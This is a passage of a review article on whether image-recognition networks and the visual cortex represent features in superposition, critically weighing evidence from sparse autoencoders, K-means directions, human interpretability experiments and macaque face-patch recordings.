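# Feature representations in artificial vision networks and the visual cortex: the evidence for shared superposition

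## Features, units and superposition in image networks and visual cortex

Image-recognition networks and the visual cortex both turn an image into the activity of many small elements, which are artificial neurons in the networks and nerve cells in the cortex. Researchers in both fields have long tried to work out what individual elements respond to, and both have found the same mixture. Some elements respond to one kind of thing, such as faces or edges at a certain angle. Many others respond to things with no evident connection, such as cats and cars.

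The superposition hypothesis, which comes from research on artificial networks, may explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated features. It holds that a network represents more features of its input than it has neurons, so each feature must be spread over several neurons and each neuron must help represent several features. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for combinations of neurons that are easier to interpret than single neurons, first in an image network and then in three datasets of responses from visual cortex. They suggested that the brain might use superposition too. Whether it does is still an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on how terms such as "feature" and "superposition" are defined.

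### Units, activation space and features

A *unit* is one element whose response an experimenter records, whatever the element happens to be.

In a convolutional network, each layer slides a set of small filters over the image, and each filter produces a grid of responses, one per position. Klindt and colleagues treat each filter as one unit by averaging its grid into a single number, which discards where in the image the filter responded. The layer they studied most closely has 256 units. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches and keeps a list of numbers for each patch. Successive layers update these lists while exchanging information between patches. A unit in a vision transformer is one entry in the list, or one neuron in the small networks (called MLPs) inside each layer.

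Cortical recordings differ in how many cells they combine. With a fine electrode, an experimenter can identify one cell's electrical spikes by their shape and measure that neuron's response by counting them in the fraction of a second after an image appears. Often the electrode picks up several neighbouring cells whose spikes the experimenter cannot separate, and the unit is then a multi-unit site. Functional MRI, the usual method in humans, measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, typically a few millimetres across. A voxel pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of cells over several seconds. A voxel that responds to both faces and houses may contain separate cells for each, so its mixed response is weak evidence about how any one cell behaves. The same problem applies to multi-unit sites, on a smaller scale.

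For each image, *m* units of any kind give *m* numbers. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in the *activation space*, which has one axis per unit. A *direction* in this space is a weighted combination of units, and the response along it is the sum of the units' responses, each multiplied by its weight. A single unit is a direction with only one nonzero weight.

Single units are then only a few of infinitely many directions, and it isn't obvious why they should mean something. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that whether to expect this depends on the architecture. A convolutional network passes each unit separately through a non-linear function, typically the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. This makes the unit axes different from all other directions, and features somewhat more likely to line up with them. Elhage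 and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. The per-patch lists in a transformer (its "residual stream") have no such step. One could scramble their axes and undo the scrambling in the weights that follow without changing the network's output, so there is little reason to look for meaning in single entries. The neurons in a transformer's MLPs do have their own non-linearity, as do nerve cells. Nerve cells also use energy to spike, which is a common argument for why they might specialise.

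A *feature* is a property of images that a system represents, such as an edge orientation or the presence of a face. This definition is loose, but nobody has a much better one. Elhage and colleagues consider three without committing to any. The first counts any function of the image, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat" and so seems wrong. The second counts only properties that people understand, so a network could never have a feature that people haven't thought of. They lean towards the third, which counts any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. Klindt and colleagues needed a definition they could measure, so they used what human observers can discern.

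### From single cells to mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists first looked for visual features in single cells. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from a cell in a cat's visual cortex that did not respond to the light and dark spots they showed it. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of that research, recounts that when they slid in another black dot, the cell fired "like a machine gun". It was responding to the moving edge of the glass slide. Such findings led to a standard model of the visual pathway, in which early cells extract oriented lines, later cells combine these into more complex shapes, and single cells at the top stand for whole objects such as a hand or a friend's face.

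Barlow (1972), in *Single Units and Sensation*, condensed the outlook into five "dogmas". According to the second, the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with the minimum number of active neurons. This principle minimises how many cells fire at once, whereas superposition reduces the total number of cells the system needs.

Researchers later turned to population codes, in which the pattern across many cells carries the information. These codes are usually called "distributed", but Elhage and colleagues point out that the word covers two different things. For sixteen stimuli, made up of four shapes in four colours, a fully local code has sixteen neurons, one for red triangles, one for red squares and so on. One kind of distributed code has four shape neurons and four colour neurons, which represent independent features separately. The other kind numbers the stimuli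 in binary and uses only four neurons, so it represents more items than there are neurons. Only the binary code resembles superposition, and it works only if the system never has to represent two stimuli at once.

*Mixed selectivity* is a unit's response to several unrelated features, which researchers on artificial networks call polysemanticity. According to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Rigotti and colleagues (2013) coined the neuroscientific term for cells in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and working memory. That literature is mainly interested in non-linear mixing, and a second review, *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, explains why. Suppose one cell responds to red, another to triangles, and a third cell's response is the sum of the other two. The third cell adds no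 dimension, because the joint responses of all three still lie in a plane. A cell that fires only for red triangles does add a dimension, so a simple weighted sum of the responses can then make distinctions it could not make before, such as "red triangles and blue squares, but not blue triangles or red squares".

Superposition mixes features linearly, and it saves dimensions instead of adding them. A neuroscientist and an interpretability researcher can therefore agree that a cell responds to two unrelated things but have nearly opposite ideas of what that is good for. The first review also notes that recordings have shown purely linear mixing only marginally. If that were also true in visual cortex, it would look like evidence against superposition, though perhaps weaker evidence than it seems, because linearity depends on the choice of features. A cell that combines colour and shape non-linearly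 may be perfectly linear if "red triangle" is counted as a feature of its own.

### More features than units

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, give the definition in its barest form. Let *z* be the list of *n* feature values for an image, with zeros for the features that are absent, and let *y* be the responses of the *m* units. The system is in *superposition* if

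*y* = *Az*, with *m* < *n*.

Here *A* is a table of weights with *m* rows and *n* columns. Each column is the direction in which one feature changes the activity, and each row lists how one unit responds to all the features. An *m*-dimensional space can have at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions, so if *n* is greater than *m*, some columns must overlap. Only the step from features to units has to be linear, so the features may be highly complicated functions of the pixels.

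Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, use a looser definition, which requires linearity and some non-perpendicular directions but allows more units than features. They also tested linearity in a vision transformer by showing it a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The sum of the first two response patterns was close to the third. Over ten such sets, a small sample, the effect was statistically clear in the network's responses and absent in the raw pixels. The test does not show whether *m* < *n*. Neither does the theorem they cite to explain why trained classifiers should become linear, because it assumes equal numbers of units and features.

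The smallest interesting case has two units and three features, such as faces, wheels and lettering. The features' directions can point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, which Elhage and colleagues give as the best arrangement when the three are equally important and equally sparse. In one orientation of the triangle, a face changes the two units by (0.5, 0.87), a wheel by (0.5, −0.87) and lettering by (−1, 0). A feature can be read back by multiplying each unit's response by that feature's weight for the unit and adding the results.

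| Image contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Face readout | Wheel readout | Lettering readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wheel | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Lettering | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Face and wheel | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 has mixed selectivity because its activity rises for both faces and wheels. A face alone produces the correct readout of 1 for faces and a spurious −0.5, called *interference*, for each of the other two features. Because the interference is negative here, a ReLU after the readout removes it and leaves the correct answer. When a face and a wheel appear together, the readout for each falls to half its correct value. When all three features are present, the units return to zero, the same values they have for an empty picture.

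Elhage and colleagues studied which arrangements of features small networks learn in training. The networks had to compress *n* made-up feature values into *m* units and then reconstruct them, with a ReLU at the output. Each feature was zero with a set probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. With five features of unequal importance and two units, a network trained on dense features gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A purely linear network never represents more features than it has units, because the interference always adds more error than representing the extra feature removes. With a ReLU, when only one feature is present at a time, negative interference adds no error, and a small negative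 offset at the output removes weak positive interference.

The toy networks were tiny, and the experimenters knew the features because they had defined them. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalises to real networks. Their evidence for vision is circumstantial. The toy models predict more mixing for rarer features. Consistent with this, the share of neurons with mixed selectivity grows with depth in InceptionV1, an image network that interpretability researchers have examined in detail, and deeper features (a floppy ear, say, compared with an edge) are presumably rarer in images.

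### Why sparse features survive

The triangle has a second difficulty. Adding the same amount to all three features changes neither unit's activity, so the activity (0.5, 0.87) could come from a face alone or from a face at strength 2 with a wheel and lettering each at strength 1. The activities of two units are not enough to determine the strengths of three features. But images rarely contain more than one of these features, so choosing the face alone will nearly always be right.

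This is the principle of compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics concerned with recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements. Recovery works if the list is *sparse*, with at most *k* of its *n* entries nonzero, and if the measurements roughly preserve the distances between sparse lists, so that two different sparse lists never produce nearly the same measurements. Random weights satisfy the second condition with high probability once the number of units *m* is of order *k* ln(*n*/*k*). If 50 of 10,000 features are present in an image, this is about 265 units, multiplied by a constant that the formula doesn't specify.

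The number depends on *n* only through a logarithm, but Elhage and colleagues point out that if each feature appears in a fixed fraction of images, doubling the number of features also doubles the number present at once. The number of features that fit then grows only in proportion to the number of units, at a ratio set by sparsity.

Trained networks seem to follow the same scaling. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on 10,000 equally common features, with 50 active on average, and varied the number of units. Below a critical width, the network left out some features, although they were no different from the ones it kept. Above that width, it represented every feature. As in compressed sensing, the critical width grows as *E* log(*n*/*E*), where *E* is the average number of active features. Even below the critical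 width, the network represented more features than it had units, so a system can be in superposition and still lack many features of its input. When some features are more common than others, the network tends to keep the common ones.

### Sparse autoencoders and sparse coding

Compressed sensing assumes the weights *A* are known. Someone who records from a network or a cortex has only the recorded activity *y*, and must estimate both the features' directions and their values from it. The most popular tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained on that activity.

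A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, a sparsity rule and a decoder. The encoder computes latent variables, usually many more than there are units, each of them a weighted sum of the unit responses followed by a ReLU. The sparsity rule keeps most latent variables at zero for any one image. It can add a penalty to the training objective that grows with the total size of the latent variables, or it can keep only the *k* largest, a variant called TopK. The decoder gives each latent variable a direction in activation space, scales that direction by the variable's value, and sums the results to rebuild *y*. Training adjusts all the weights to make the rebuilt activity match the recorded activity. If training succeeds, the decoder's directions estimate the columns of *A*, and the latent variables estimate *z*.

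Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often recover features only in part. Klindt and colleagues (2025) cite a proof by O'Neill and colleagues that SAEs fall short of the recovery that compressed sensing allows. An encoder made of one weighted sum and a ReLU is too simple to infer the features properly, and a more elaborate encoder recovers more. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty also shrink the values of the latent variables that remain active. The experimenter chooses the number of latent variables, and an SAE with ten times as many latent variables as units will return that many directions whether or not the system has that many features, so its size is no evidence of superposition.

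Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) descend from *sparse coding*, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed in 1996 as an account of the primary visual cortex. Their model represents each patch of an image as a sum of a few elements from a large stock, with one unit for each element. The units outnumber the inputs, and few of them fire for any given patch. This is close to what Barlow had in mind, and it implies that a single unit is the right place to look for a feature. In superposition, the features outnumber the units, and each feature is spread over several units. An SAE breaks recorded activity into a few elements from a large stock, as Olshausen and Field's model does with pixels. The two ideas therefore share their mathematics, but they lead to different predictions about a population of cells.

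A brain could use both sparse and compressed codes. Elhage and colleagues mention a neuroscience hypothesis that brain areas compute with sparse codes and compress them only to send them along a limited number of nerve fibres. They doubt that computation and compression have to be so cleanly separated, because their toy networks could carry out simple computations on features in superposition without unpacking them first.

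### The question in testable form

One can test whether combinations of units describe the code better than single units do and, if so, whether that is because there are more features than units.

Answering yes to the first part does not settle the second. Suppose one unit carries the sum of two features and another carries their difference. Both units have mixed selectivity and each feature has a clean direction of its own, but nothing is in superposition because there are only two features for two units. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes this and other ways to get mixed responses without superposition. Cortical recordings add another problem, because *m* counts only the recorded units, a minute share of the cells in the area. Features may well outnumber a hundred recorded cells without outnumbering the millions around them. Most experiments so far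 address the first part, which needs only responses to images and some measure of how interpretable a direction is. To address the second, one would want to count features, and in 2022 Elhage and colleagues still listed a statistical test for superposition among their open questions.

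## Are combinations of units in image networks easier to interpret than single units?

Comparing single units with combinations of units requires a score for how interpretable each is. The most direct way to get one is to test people. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses on about eighty units from each of nine image networks.

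In each trial, a participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, and has to pick which of two new images also activates it strongly. This should be easier if the unit responds to one recognisable thing than if it responds to both cats and cars. In ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, participants chose correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People can therefore already interpret single units in this network fairly well, and combinations would have to score higher than this to be easier to interpret.

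The true baseline for this task is above 50%, though. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task but replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which carry almost no information about what the unit responds to. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They could work by elimination. If the weakly activating images show corn, the unit is not a corn detector, so a query image with corn is probably the wrong one. ResNet50 originally scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but after subtracting each network's baseline, ResNet50 is three or four points behind. Comparisons between units and other directions have the same weakness unless elimination helps equally with both.

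### An automatic substitute for human judges

Human tests are also expensive (Klindt and colleagues put the bill for the 2023 experiment at $12,000), and every new direction needs new trials. They therefore replaced the human judges with a number, the *interpretability index*. For a direction *u*, one ranks all images in a dataset by the response along *u* and keeps the top five. The index is the average similarity over the ten pairs that these five images form:

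II(*u*) = average of sim(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ) over all pairs of the five top images.

If a unit responds to one kind of thing, its top five images should resemble each other. If it responds to both cats and cars, those images will probably be a mixture, and the index will be lower.

The index then depends on how similarity is measured, and Klindt and colleagues used three measures. The simplest compares the average colour of the two images. The second, LPIPS, passes both images through a network trained to classify images and compares the responses in several of its layers, using learned weights. The third is 1 if the two images have the same class label, such as "truck", and 0 otherwise. Most of the results use LPIPS. LPIPS measures distance, so the index presumably uses its negative, which would explain why the published values are below zero.

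To compare their method with human judgement, Klindt and colleagues wrote a program that performs the human task, but they did not test the index itself against people. For each of the two query images, the program computes the similarity to the closest of the nine strongly activating images, then picks the query with the higher value. They compared its answers with the choices people made in the 2023 experiment and measured agreement by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The highest AUC was 0.71, in the early part of ResNet50. Agreement was worse in later layers, and two other networks showed the same pattern.

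An AUC of 0.71 is modest, which may be partly because the program ignores the weakly activating images and so cannot work by elimination as people can. It is also untested whether the result holds for the index, which uses five images instead of nine and involves no query. The human data came from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, whereas Klindt and colleagues used the index on a network trained on a different collection. They preferred the index to the program's accuracy because that accuracy is often close to 100% and so barely distinguishes between directions.

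Klindt and colleagues do offer one indirect sign that the index measures something real. Sharkey and colleagues had trained sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with known features and measured how well the autoencoders recovered those features as the sparsity penalty changed. When Klindt and colleagues varied the penalty on real network activity, the index rose and fell in much the same way. But this is only a resemblance between two curves, and many scores could peak at an intermediate penalty.

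### Searching one layer for better directions

Because the agreement with people held only for early layers, Klindt and colleagues ran their main search in the first block of a ResNet50. They used a published network already trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

They tried several ways of finding directions in the activity of the block's 256 units:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the activity varies most.
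- Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the responses are as statistically independent as possible.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) rebuilds each pattern of activity by adding up parts, with no negative amounts allowed.
- K-means sorts the images into *K* groups with similar patterns of activity, and the average pattern of each group becomes a direction.
- The sparse autoencoder was a small one, of the early kind that Sharkey and colleagues had used.

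K-means directions had the highest average index, at −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best autoencoder, which still scored higher than single units. The index has arbitrary units, so these scores rank the methods but are a poor measure of the size of the gain. K-means outperformed single units for every LPIPS layer that Klindt and colleagues tried. It also did so when they split the units at the median index and ran K-means separately on the better and worse halves. The directions from the two halves scored about the same.

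The program that performs the human task was also more accurate for K-means directions than for single units. Klindt and colleagues made the task harder by drawing the images from the middle of a direction's range of responses instead of its extremes. This test is useful because the five images that activate a unit most can be a poor guide to its responses to other images. Accuracy fell for both units and K-means directions, but it remained higher for the K-means directions at every level of difficulty and for all three similarity measures. The gain was largest for colour and smallest for class labels, so at least in this early layer, much of what the combinations make clearer is fairly simple.

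Some single units had a high index on their own, and their activity tended to be the least correlated with the average of the other units. Klindt and colleagues connect this to the ReLU, which can set the other units' activity to zero, so that one unit alone represents some images.

### Where the gain comes from

The gain was the same with 128, 256 and 512 groups. With 128 groups there are half as many directions as units, so the gain does not require more features than units. K-means also puts each image in exactly one group, whereas in superposition several features can occur together and their effects on the units add up. The centre of a group may be the typical response to a common kind of picture, such as a dark object against a blue sky, which may itself contain several features.

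Scoring K-means this way is also somewhat circular. K-means groups images that produce similar activity in the early layers of one convolutional network, and LPIPS measures their similarity by the activity they produce in another. The early layers of these networks tend to detect much the same edges and colours, so images that are close together in one should also be close together in the other. In two follow-up analyses, Klindt and colleagues rank images by their distance from the group's centre instead of by a weighted sum of the units. (The two rankings agree if all patterns of activity have the same length.) The top five are then the five images closest to a single point. A single unit has no such advantage, since two images can activate it equally strongly and differ in everything else.

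One of the follow-ups has a similar problem. Klindt and colleagues mapped images by their LPIPS distances and found that units with a high index respond to images that lie close together on the map. But the index is itself an average of LPIPS similarities between a unit's top images, so this result follows almost entirely from how the index is defined.

The index should be compared with a chance baseline, such as its value for random directions, or for K-means directions found after shuffling each unit's responses across images. Klindt and colleagues report neither. In their closest test, they moved step by step from the centre of one group to the centre of a very different one. The index was high at both ends and dropped sharply in between. This shows that the centres are special compared with points between them, but the images nearest to a point halfway between two unlike groups will naturally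 be mixed.

The missing baseline could matter a good deal. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), a study of language models, compares two methods of reading a model's internal weights as lists of words, and automatically scores how well the words belong together. One method produced higher scores for the real weights but also for randomly generated ones, so a direct comparison would have greatly exaggerated the improvement. Most directions in the real weights were no more interpretable than random ones, but a minority were much more so.

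Klindt and colleagues repeated their analysis on a network with untrained, random weights, a strong control that Bricken and colleagues had already used for language models. K-means directions were again easier to interpret than single units. An untrained network cannot have learned to pack features into its units, so this gap alone is not evidence of a learned code. The gap probably reflects structure in the images, which random filters preserve and K-means then finds.

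This control doesn't rule out superposition in the purely geometric sense, because random weights also spread each image feature over many units, and compressed sensing can recover sparse features from that arrangement. In the untrained network, colour was the best guide to which images a unit or direction preferred. After training, class labels became a better guide. Because this shift occurred for single units as well as combinations, it shows that training changed what the layer represents but doesn't show how the layer stores it.

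### Adding units in pairs

K-means directions can involve all 256 units. Klindt and colleagues also asked whether very small combinations help, and for this they defined *feature synergy*. They rescaled the activity of each unit to the same mean and spread, added the activities of two units *a* and *b*, and compared the index of the sum with that of the better unit:

Synergy(*a*, *b*) = II(*a* + *b*) − max[II(*a*), II(*b*)].

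Suppose one unit responds to cats and cars and another to cats and horses. Their sum responds most strongly to cats, because both units respond to them, so its top images are all cats and the synergy is positive. Subtracting the better of the two units' scores prevents a pair from scoring highly merely because one unit was already easy to interpret.

The 256 units form 32,640 pairs. Most pairs had negative synergy, meaning that adding the two units together reduced interpretability, but Klindt and colleagues report that "a good fraction" improved. Pairs with correlated activity had slightly higher synergy, although correlation explained only a little of the variation, and the sums of some uncorrelated pairs were very easy to interpret. Units that already had a high interpretability index gained less from being added to their best partner.

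The positive fraction is weaker evidence than it seems. If the index were pure noise, with the scores of *a*, *b* and their sum drawn independently from the same distribution, the sum would score highest in a third of all cases, or 10,880 pairs. The real index is not pure noise, but it depends on only five images per direction, so a lucky set of five can raise it. The two example pairs that Klindt and colleagues show have the highest synergy of all 32,640, and the top two would look good under almost any hypothesis. One could choose the best pairs with half of the images and score them with the other half, but they report no such check.

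The link between synergy and a unit's own index also has a simple explanation. The formula subtracts at least that index from the score of the sum, so a unit with a high index has less room to improve, whatever the network is doing. Synergy can also arise without superposition, as with the two units that carry the sum and the difference of two features. The synergies can still be real, but their number and pattern, which reappear when Klindt and colleagues apply the method to recordings from visual cortex, are weak evidence about the code.

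### When people compare units with learned directions

Testing with people avoids the circularity of using one network to score another network's combinations of units. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 people for the two-image task. One group saw single units, and the other saw directions learned from the activity of the same layers. The study used 80 units each from ResNet50 and VGG16, an older convolutional network, both trained on ImageNet.

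They matched each unit with a direction. To find it, they took the 300 images that activated the unit most, applied NMF to the whole layer's activity on those images to get ten directions, and kept the one that was most often the strongest. If a unit responds to a mixture of things, this should isolate the most common one. They also checked that the network's decisions depended on these directions at least as much as on the units, since a direction that is easy to recognise but doesn't affect those decisions would be of little interest.

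The first experiment used the original task. In the other two, Colin and colleagues tried to stop participants from solving the task by elimination. They chose the weakly activating images from the same classes as the strongly activating ones, or from related classes, so that participants could no longer reason that the unit "is not about monkeys".

| Experiment | Single units, correct choices | Learned directions, correct choices |
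|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched classes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched classes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences are statistically significant, and each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. For ResNet50, the gap nearly doubled after the correction, from 4.7 to 8.9 points, which suggests that elimination had made the advantage look smaller than it was. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials themselves and found that the correction had only partly worked.

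This is the best evidence so far that combinations are easier to interpret than single units. The effect is not large, because people already understood the single units fairly well. The comparison also somewhat favours the learned directions, because Colin and colleagues picked the most frequent of ten candidates for each unit. No third group saw random directions or directions from an untrained network.

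They also report that the benefit grows with depth. Scores for learned directions rose in deeper layers of both networks, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. The correlations for single units, 0.09 and 0.24, were not significant after correction for multiple tests. This difference in significance does not establish that the correlations themselves differ, and in VGG16 they are fairly close. If the trend is real, it fits the expectation that later layers mix more features. It also means that Klindt and colleagues, whose index works only in early layers, looked where the benefit is smallest.

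It is harder to tell whether any of this comes from superposition. Colin and colleagues measured how far each learned direction is concentrated on single units, on a scale from 0 for weights spread evenly over the layer to 1 for a single unit. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16, which they take as a sign of more superposition in ResNet50. Consistent with that reading, ResNet50 was the more interpretable network when people judged learned directions, but the two were indistinguishable when people judged units. However, the measure only captures how widely a direction is spread, so a layer with exactly as many features as units would also get a low value if each feature's direction lay at an angle to the unit axes. Examining ten directions at a time, in layers with up to hundreds or thousands of units, also cannot show that the features outnumber the units.

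*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* presents evidence that, in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, explanations based on principal components of the activations are more complete and more interpretable than those based on single units. Principal components are perpendicular and never outnumber the units, so this gain does not require superposition.

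### Sparse autoencoders on vision transformers

Researchers have since turned from K-means and NMF to much larger sparse autoencoders, which are a better match for the superposition hypothesis.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues trained autoencoders on the final layers of six vision transformers, with ten times as many latent variables as units and only 38 active at each position in the image. They replaced the two-image task with two tasks that participants can't solve by eliminating a wrong answer. In the first, a participant studies images that activate a latent variable, with heatmaps showing where it is active, and then clicks on the place in a new image where it should be active. In the second, a participant describes in words what the latent variable responds to.

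The median score for clicking ranged from 71 to 86 across the six networks, where 50 is chance, so people could find many of these latent variables in images they had not seen before. The two networks trained on labelled images did best overall. Newer networks trained without such labels, including DINOv2, did worse than the labelled network of the same size. People's sense that a latent variable is coherent can be misleading. Participants were more confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's latent variables than in those of any other network's, yet DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicking and the lowest agreement between descriptions.

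Across the six networks, people did better on networks whose latent variables were active in small, well-defined parts of the image. Zimmermann and colleagues had tested a similar idea on single units. They found no meaningful relation between how well people understood a unit and either how concentrated its activity was within an image or how few images it was active on. The two findings are compatible, because one compares whole networks and the other compares units, and six networks are too few for a firm conclusion. But sparse autoencoders mainly enforce sparse activity, which, at least for single units, did not predict whether a person could understand them.

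In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) examined the scores that researchers use in place of human tests. They adapted a method from work on language models. A captioning model describes small patches of the images that most activate a latent variable. A language model takes the captions and the activity in each patch and generates an explanation, such as "branches". It then uses this explanation to predict the activity in patches of other images, half of them chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. This method included a chance baseline, which the interpretability index lacked. In one setup, the score was 0.35 with the correct captions and about zero with shuffled captions.

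Chiaburu and colleagues computed this score and several standard ones for 27 combinations of network, image set and type of autoencoder. Most of the scores were at best moderately related. Like the interpretability index, the monosemanticity score, one of the standard ones, is based on the similarity between images that activate a latent variable. The autoencoder with the best prediction score had the second-lowest monosemanticity score of the 27. If explanations can be good even when the top images are relatively dissimilar, the index of Klindt and colleagues may measure only one aspect of what people mean by interpretable.

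These results also need caution. The comparison uses averages over whole autoencoders, so it does not show that the scores disagree about individual latent variables. Many of the autoencoders were hardly sparse. In the simplest type, about half of the latent variables were active at once, while the theory assumes that only a few are. The check against human judgement covered only two latent variables and 14 images, and gave a correlation of 0.62 with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

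Neither set of experiments ran the same tests on single units as on the directions that autoencoders find in image networks. The experiments show that people can understand many of these directions, but not that the directions are easier to understand than single units. It is also unclear how many of the directions reflect the network itself rather than the particular autoencoder training run. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on each of the six transformers, changing only the random starting point, between 50% and 84% of the original directions had a reasonably close match in the new set. People found the matched directions about as easy to locate as the full set, so ease of interpretation did not indicate whether a direction would reappear.

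## The same test on recordings from monkey and human visual cortex

Klindt and colleagues applied the same method to three published sets of brain recordings, two from macaque monkeys and one from people. Their program performed the two-image task more accurately for K-means directions than for single units in all three datasets.

Noise complicates the test on brain recordings. A trained network always responds to an image in the same way, but a nerve cell's spike count varies between presentations of the same image. A direction that combines many units averages out some of this noise. Suppose a unit's responses to a set of images correlate at 0.5 between one presentation and the next. If ten such units have the same tuning and independent noise, their average correlates at 0.91. The images that drive the average most strongly are then much less likely to be there by chance, so they should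 look more alike, even though the average represents only what each unit already represents.

### Face cells and other objects

The first dataset comes from *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific* (Vinken, Prince and colleagues, 2023). The team recorded in and around the macaque face patches, which are clusters of cells that respond more to faces than to other objects. These patches are in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. Researchers had previously studied these cells almost exclusively with faces.

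Vinken and colleagues also found that face cells gave graded responses to hundreds of other objects. These responses predicted how selective a cell was for faces and revealed aspects of its tuning that its responses to faces did not. Colour and simple shape properties did not explain the relationship. They concluded that face cells represent a general space of object properties, and that the images that excite a cell most do not fully describe its tuning.

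Klindt and colleagues used the responses of 449 sites to 1,379 images, 447 of faces and 932 of other objects. Some K-means groups contained faces, and others contained keyboard keys, round objects or written characters. The advantage over single sites was at least as large as in the image network, and it held over a wide range of task difficulty. They agree that the images that most excite a single neuron are a poor guide to that neuron, but argue that such images are meaningful for combinations of neurons. They describe the object space as spanned by groups of features in superposition.

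The clusters don't establish that last point. K-means will find such groups in any code where similar objects produce similar activity, including one with a dedicated neuron for each kind of object. The clusters also don't show whether face cells use a general code, because a code specialised for faces would produce a group of faces too.

The circularity that weakened the network result is less of a problem here, because K-means groups activity from a brain rather than from a network like the one behind LPIPS. Noise in the recordings may still cause K-means to group some images together, but it wouldn't make them more similar according to LPIPS, because LPIPS compares only the pictures. The advantage therefore shows that the recorded population carries information about visual similarity that is hard to see in single sites.

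Noise could be making it hard to see. One could test this by averaging each site with the few sites whose responses correlate most with its own. If these averages scored as well as the K-means directions, noise reduction would be enough to explain the gain. One could also add noise to the K-means directions until they were as unreliable as a typical site, then repeat the comparison.

As in the network, pairs of sites with correlated responses tended to have higher synergy, and sites that were already interpretable gained less from their best partner. Noise could also explain the first pattern, because adding the responses of two noisy sites with similar tuning should produce it even if neither site has mixed selectivity.

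Another possible explanation is that some electrodes mixed the responses of several cells. Klindt and colleagues call the 449 units "neurons (sites)", so some of them may be multi-unit sites. If so, a combination of sites may be easier to interpret because it undoes this mixing. Repeating the analysis only on well-isolated neurons would test this.

### A code that changes over time

Averaging responses over time can also make them look mixed. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) recorded from face patches while macaques viewed 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. They described each image by 60 numbers derived from a late layer of AlexNet. For each cell, they found the axis in this 60-dimensional space along which its response increased most, once using only the objects and once only the faces. If face cells encode faces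 the same way as other objects, the two axes should agree.

Averaged over the whole response, the face and object axes did not agree. In the middle lateral face patch, the object axes all pointed roughly towards the part of the space where faces lie, while the face axes pointed in very different directions. Neither axis explained any of the variation in a cell's responses to the other category. When Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis in 20-millisecond windows, the two axes agreed between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after the image appeared. The face axis then changed direction, clearly reversing along the two main dimensions of the space in 62% of cells, while the object axis stayed where it was. Units taken from AlexNet did not show the mismatch between face and object axes, so the method does not create it automatically.

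Shi and colleagues interpret this as a switch from detecting a face to identifying it. If they are right, the general code that Vinken and colleagues describe would fit only the early part of the response to a face. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University, told The Transmitter (*Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*) that researchers should abandon strict definitions of tuning in which a cell has a fixed response to select stimuli.

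The formula for superposition, *y* = *Az*, assumes that each feature always changes the units' activity in the same way. If the weights *A* change during the response, a spike count over the whole response combines two codes, and a cell may appear to mix features that it represents one after the other. K-means can still produce sensible groups from such data, because faces and objects can fall into different groups with separate centres. Clustering the responses separately before and after the weights change would show how much of the apparent mixing comes from that change.

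### Single neurons and single properties of faces

The second dataset avoids the problem of pooled cells because it contains 159 well-isolated neurons. They come from AM, a face patch near the front of IT cortex. Two macaques saw 2,100 greyscale photographs of faces from the front. Each photograph was shown three to five times, for 150 milliseconds each time.

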